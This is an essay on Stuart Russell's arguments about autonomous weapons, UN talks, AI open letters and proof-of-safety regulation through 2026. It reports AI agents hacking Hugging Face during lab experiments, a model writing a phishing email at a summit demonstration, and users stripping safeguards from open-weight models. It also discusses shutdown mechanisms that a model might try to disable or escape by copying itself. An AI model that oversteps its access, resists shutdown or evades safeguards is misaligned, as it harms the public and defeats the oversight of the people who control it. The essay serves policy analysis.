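American and British delegates in Geneva have argued that autonomous weapons could protect civilians by identifying targets faster and more accurately. Russell regards this as perhaps the most serious argument on their side, but replies that it assumes armies would use the new weapons just as they use piloted drones. If an autonomous strike kills half as many bystanders as a piloted one, but armies carry out four times as many strikes because they are cheap, civilian deaths double.

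In Sudan this year, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths, according to a UN figure in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). People still control those drones, so the figure doesn't show how accurate autonomous ones would be. But it does suggest that cheap, precise weapons still kill many civilians when the people using them have little wish to avoid it.

Russell now sees the early emphasis on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake. As the weapons become more accurate, the argument that they will hit the wrong targets weakens, but swarms of them become more dangerous.

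Opponents of a treaty also say that existing law is enough, because it already forbids attacks on civilians and courts can hold people responsible if they launch a weapon with criminal intent or criminal negligence. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, agrees that commanders remain responsible, but told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line, however good the technology becomes. Rules about who may be attacked also do not address scaling, because they do not limit how many of these weapons a company may make or who may buy them.

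Russell's main example of autonomous weapons in use is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate. He cites a 2021 UN report that such drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell adds the word "autonomously", but the quoted words don't establish whether a person chose the targets. He also says the attack broke the law of war because the fighters were retreating. This is doubtful, since the law generally protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, not those who retreat. The drones were in Libya despite a complete UN arms embargo, so the case also shows how easily governments can ignore a prohibition.

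Verification may be the hardest problem for a ban. Inspectors can see a drone's motors and explosives, but the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a few lines of software. Russell worked on verification of the nuclear test-ban treaty for more than a decade, and he discussed the difficulty of verifying a ban on autonomous weapons in the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*. But his 2022 article doesn't propose an inspection system.

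The article describes a compromise that would be easier to check. In 2019 a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban met at Tegmark's house in Boston and considered setting a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. Such a minimum would rule out small antipersonnel drones but let the major powers keep developing autonomous tanks and submarines. It has a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding ammunition below 400 grams. Russell thinks such a deal would be better than nothing, but he fears that it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons.

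### The second Reith Lecture

Russell gave the lecture in Manchester on 3 November 2021, and the BBC broadcast it on 8 December. He focused on the danger of cheap autonomous weapons becoming available to everyone, and was optimistic about a ban because treaties already restrict chemical and biological weapons, landmines and blinding lasers. *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’* reports his recollection that a Turkish firm built an autonomous weapon three weeks after Russian commentators said such weapons were 30 years away. In the article, however, he says the firm had unveiled the Kargu earlier in 2017, before the Russian ambassador's outburst.

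Scott called the lecture "neither neutral nor impartial" in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, a conference paper on cyber warfare. Scott timed the broadcast and found that Russell spoke for about 74% of it, while three contributors with defence jobs had less than five minutes between them. A lecturer can be expected to do most of the talking, so this is weak evidence of bias. Scott's better objection is that the BBC promised a talk on the future role of AI in warfare, but Russell talked almost entirely about weapons he wanted to ban. He left out supply lines, battle planning and software that helps commanders make decisions, where Scott expected AI to matter more.

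Scott did not think Russell was wrong about the risks, but called it naive to stop research that adversaries would continue. He also saw no sign that the British military wanted autonomous weapons, and expected Western forces to use AI mainly for supplies for the foreseeable future. That forecast now looks wrong. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

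### The UN talks and current wars

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so one government can block the rest. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines.

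*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still committed governments to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. The 128 member countries will now work on an instrument that may or may not be binding, and a group of experts will report in 2028.

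Russell counted 30 countries in favour of a ban in 2022. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots now counts 130 in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against. The figures are not directly comparable, because a binding instrument could permit some of these weapons, but support has clearly grown. Russell's appeal to self-interest has not persuaded the governments with the most advanced weapons. Stanciuc reports that, according to two EU diplomats, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

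Accounts of current wars differ partly because writers use the term "autonomous weapon" differently. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports a growing use of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon and Iran. NPR calls the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza semi-autonomous, and reports that people still control them, though very remotely. Under the definition used in the UN talks, a drone whose operator chooses the target is not an autonomous weapon. Campaigners say that armies have already tested or used fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza.

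In 2022 Russell expected the diplomacy to move to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, or outside the UN, as it did for the treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. Løvold also concludes that governments wanting binding rules must now look beyond the CCW. Russell cites the nuclear test-ban treaty as a precedent for the General Assembly route. The Assembly adopted it in 1996 after talks in a consensus body had failed. That treaty has never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, have not done so. A treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid such a condition, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

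## Open letters, AI summits and proof of safety

Only governments can agree a weapons treaty, but Russell's demands about AI in general also concern the companies that build it. Since 2023 he has signed three public statements on these demands. He has separately argued that developers should have to show a system is safe before releasing it.

### What Russell signed

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to make them stop if they did not do so quickly. Other AI research could continue, and labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared rules that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

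Russell's name comes second on the list of prominent signatories, though he told CNN that he had no part in writing the letter. Some early names were false. Pranksters or opponents added them after the letter leaked, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The number of signatories later passed 30,000.

That May, Russell signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which Abdul reported on in the Guardian. The one-sentence statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't propose a policy, which helps explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it. Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook, also signed.

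The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is the most demanding of the three. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Counts of its signatures range from 71,390, on one version of its own page, to more than 130,000.

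Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). The press called it a ban, as in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Russell's description fits the first condition but not the second, which would keep the prohibition in force even if scientists were satisfied but the public was not.

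In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from the second figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show this, because someone can want more regulation without objecting to the race.

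### Who should have to prove what

Russell made his own argument in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) and *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he submitted to the US Senate that July and December. It runs as follows:

1. Companies may run a nuclear power station or sell an aircraft or a medicine only after showing that it meets safety standards.
2. Advanced AI could do even more damage, up to human extinction.
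3. Developers cannot yet show that it is safe.
4. They should therefore not release it until they can.

"If that's not possible, so be it," Russell wrote. He added that the rules for sandwiches far outnumber those for AI.

The second premise rests on the argument about loss of control. For the third, Russell asked CNN's readers to picture a language model as a chain-link fence covering 500 square miles, with about a trillion adjustable links. Developers tune the links until the model predicts the next word well, then correct its bad answers, which he compared to telling a dog "Good dog!" or "Bad dog!" Making companies publish the links' settings would achieve little, because the companies don't understand them either.

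The rule need not amount to a ban, even if nobody can prove such a system safe. Regulators require trials of a medicine rather than mathematical proof, and doctors have used some drugs for decades without knowing how they work. Developers could likewise test a model many times and report the failures.

Such tests establish little when failures are rare and serious. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With a million uses a day, that still allows almost 1,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Russell's group found that an average player could beat Go programs rated far above the best human by playing in an unusual but legal style. Ordinary games had not revealed this weakness.

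Russell concedes that nobody knows how to write a rule that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity. He instead proposes "red lines" that would require developers to prove that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, disclose classified information or defame real people. Regulators would remove any system that crossed one. He calls these requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety, yet the defamation rule alone might keep every language model that sometimes invents facts off the market, because such a model could invent one about a real person. Russell would probably not mind, since he wants the rules to push developers into research on controllable systems.

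OpenAI's agents crossed one of these lines in the summer of 2026 when they hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Michael I. Jordan told Cerf that the company had been running "rather stupid experiments" in which it let the agents act freely. If he is right, a test required before release would have come too late to prevent the hack. Regulators would also need rules for work inside the laboratory, which was the stage the pause letter targeted.

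### The light touch and the summits

In May 2023 Russell accused the British government of ignoring its own officials. He told The Times that the Foreign Office had consulted widely and concluded that loss of control was plausible and extremely serious, but that ministers then chose a light-touch approach, as if AI were no different from making cars. *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’* (Freeman, 2023), published by The Independent, credits his remarks to The Times, which makes it more likely that Taylor's Guardian piece of the same day also drew on The Times.

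Russell sounded more radical there than he did elsewhere that month. Freeman quotes him as saying that anyone who cannot say how people will keep power over more powerful machines should "stop doing the research". He told CNN that the aim was to make AI controllable, not to stop it from becoming more intelligent than people, just as aeroplanes may fly at any speed if they are safe. The two remarks are compatible if research may resume once someone has an answer. He also told CNN that each major country would need an agency like America's aviation regulator, and that the agencies would have to coordinate so that developers could not move to wherever the rules were weakest.

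Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reports that in October Russell had helped convene scientists from China and the West at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, where they jointly called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks. The Existential Risk Observatory and Conjecture's *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell* advertised a talk by him just outside Bletchley Park on the eve of the summit.

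Russell had wanted governments to settle the outline of an international agreement before they met. Pocketmags reports that 28 countries sent representatives, and the result was the Bletchley Declaration. *AI Safety Summit* (McQuiston, 2023) describes the declaration as a policy paper on the importance of cooperation. Its commitment to study risks together is much weaker than a requirement to prove safety. That December, Russell told senators about a demonstration at the summit in which a language model wrote to a fictional Harvard student about unpaid fees and linked to a fake login page designed to steal passwords. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

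### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the social harms of AI, called the pause letter sensationalist, although its first footnote cites a paper she co-wrote. She and other critics think that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions. The Guardian probably reported this objection within days, since other writers cite Kari Paul's Guardian report, "Letter signed by Elon Musk demanding AI research pause sparks controversy", for it.

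In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the objection into two claims. The first is that talk of extinction brings AI more hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, and turns public debate and legislation towards the future. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. They find no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer.

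Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the objection on 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite all the items from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. The table, from their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), gives the effect of reading about existential threats. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses.

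| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | not asked | -0.42 | +0.11 |

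Only the fall of 0.42 supports the objection, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect readers' worries, and it bears directly on newspaper coverage. It provides little evidence of how ministers spend their time or where research money goes, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as open questions. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing extinction before the Bletchley summit, but it is not known whether those discussions displaced others.

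Russell himself asked for both. His proposals to the Senate began with urgent regulation of current problems, including labels on machine-generated content and a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine.

His warnings about existential risk may also be less effective than other messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

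### Science fiction, or a story that suits the industry

The argument intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In an October 2026 article for Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball replied that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He argued that technology companies promote a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the danger becomes part of the advertising. He was dismayed that the press had given so much space to the warnings and so little to where they came from.

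Ball's criticism fits the 2023 extinction statement fairly well, because chief executives signed it and it required nothing of them. Peta Masters raised a similar concern in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), writing that leading developers have an interest in mystifying non-specialists. A company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, however. Ball's criticism also fits Russell badly, because he is an academic who was giving these warnings years before ChatGPT, and his rules could take the companies' main products off the market.

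Jordan dismisses the companies' own calls for regulation as "theater". He told Cerf that the companies intend to carry on regardless and want total control over how governments regulate them. He blamed the Hugging Face hack on bad engineering, and said that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go.

That comparison is very close to Russell's first premise. Jordan thinks superintelligence is science fiction, but he too expects AI companies to meet the standards of older and more careful industries. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, likewise argue that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn about their own technology. A government could therefore put the burden of proof on developers without taking a view on whether AI could cause extinction. It would then ask for evidence about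 ordinary accidents, which is easier to supply.

### Enforcing a pause, and locks in chips

The signatories of the pause letter wanted a "public and verifiable" halt but did not explain how anyone would verify it. No general pause followed, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. A lab or country that stopped alone would have lost ground to its rivals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are helping China catch up with the United States.

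Russell answers that every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control, so governments should be able to agree, as they did on CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer. The same appeal to self-interest has so far failed in the talks on autonomous weapons.

Even a treaty between governments would not recall a model that people have already downloaded. In November 2026 Russell told ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster, that within a year open-weight models could become as dangerous as weapons in the hands of billions of people. Users could strip out the safeguards and get help making biological weapons. He suggested that manufacturers build chips with a security lock that nobody can remove, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), a short summary of the interview.

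Russell had described the idea more fully in 2023. Computers now run any program that they haven't identified as dangerous, and he wants them to run only programs verified as safe. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so governments would have only a few manufacturers to regulate. At first, a chip would check only that an authorised producer had signed the program cryptographically, much as web browsers do. Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof that it is safe, which the chip would check.

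A signature shows who issued a program but doesn't prove that it is safe, and whoever authorises the producers would decide what everyone else's computers may run. The later version needs no such authority, but it needs an exact definition of "safe", and Russell admits that nobody can yet write one for the worst risks. Timing is a problem for both versions, because if dangerous open-weight models are only a year away, people will be able to run the first of them on chips they already own.

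Russell also told ERR that AI agents need a universal shutdown mechanism, which he expects to be hard to build. It would use a secret code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

### What governments had done by December 2026

The United States has relied on voluntary commitments, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Despite its name, the accord has little to do with the call for a prohibition that Russell signed. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

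Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This partly meets the pause letter's demand for outside auditing. But minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors must be hired. An audit of a company's controls also falls far short of proving that its model is safe. OpenAI itself decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, whereas Russell would have a regulator make that decision.

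The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has moved closer to Russell's language. On 30 November he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. Britain still has no dedicated AI law, more than three years after Russell complained about the light touch.
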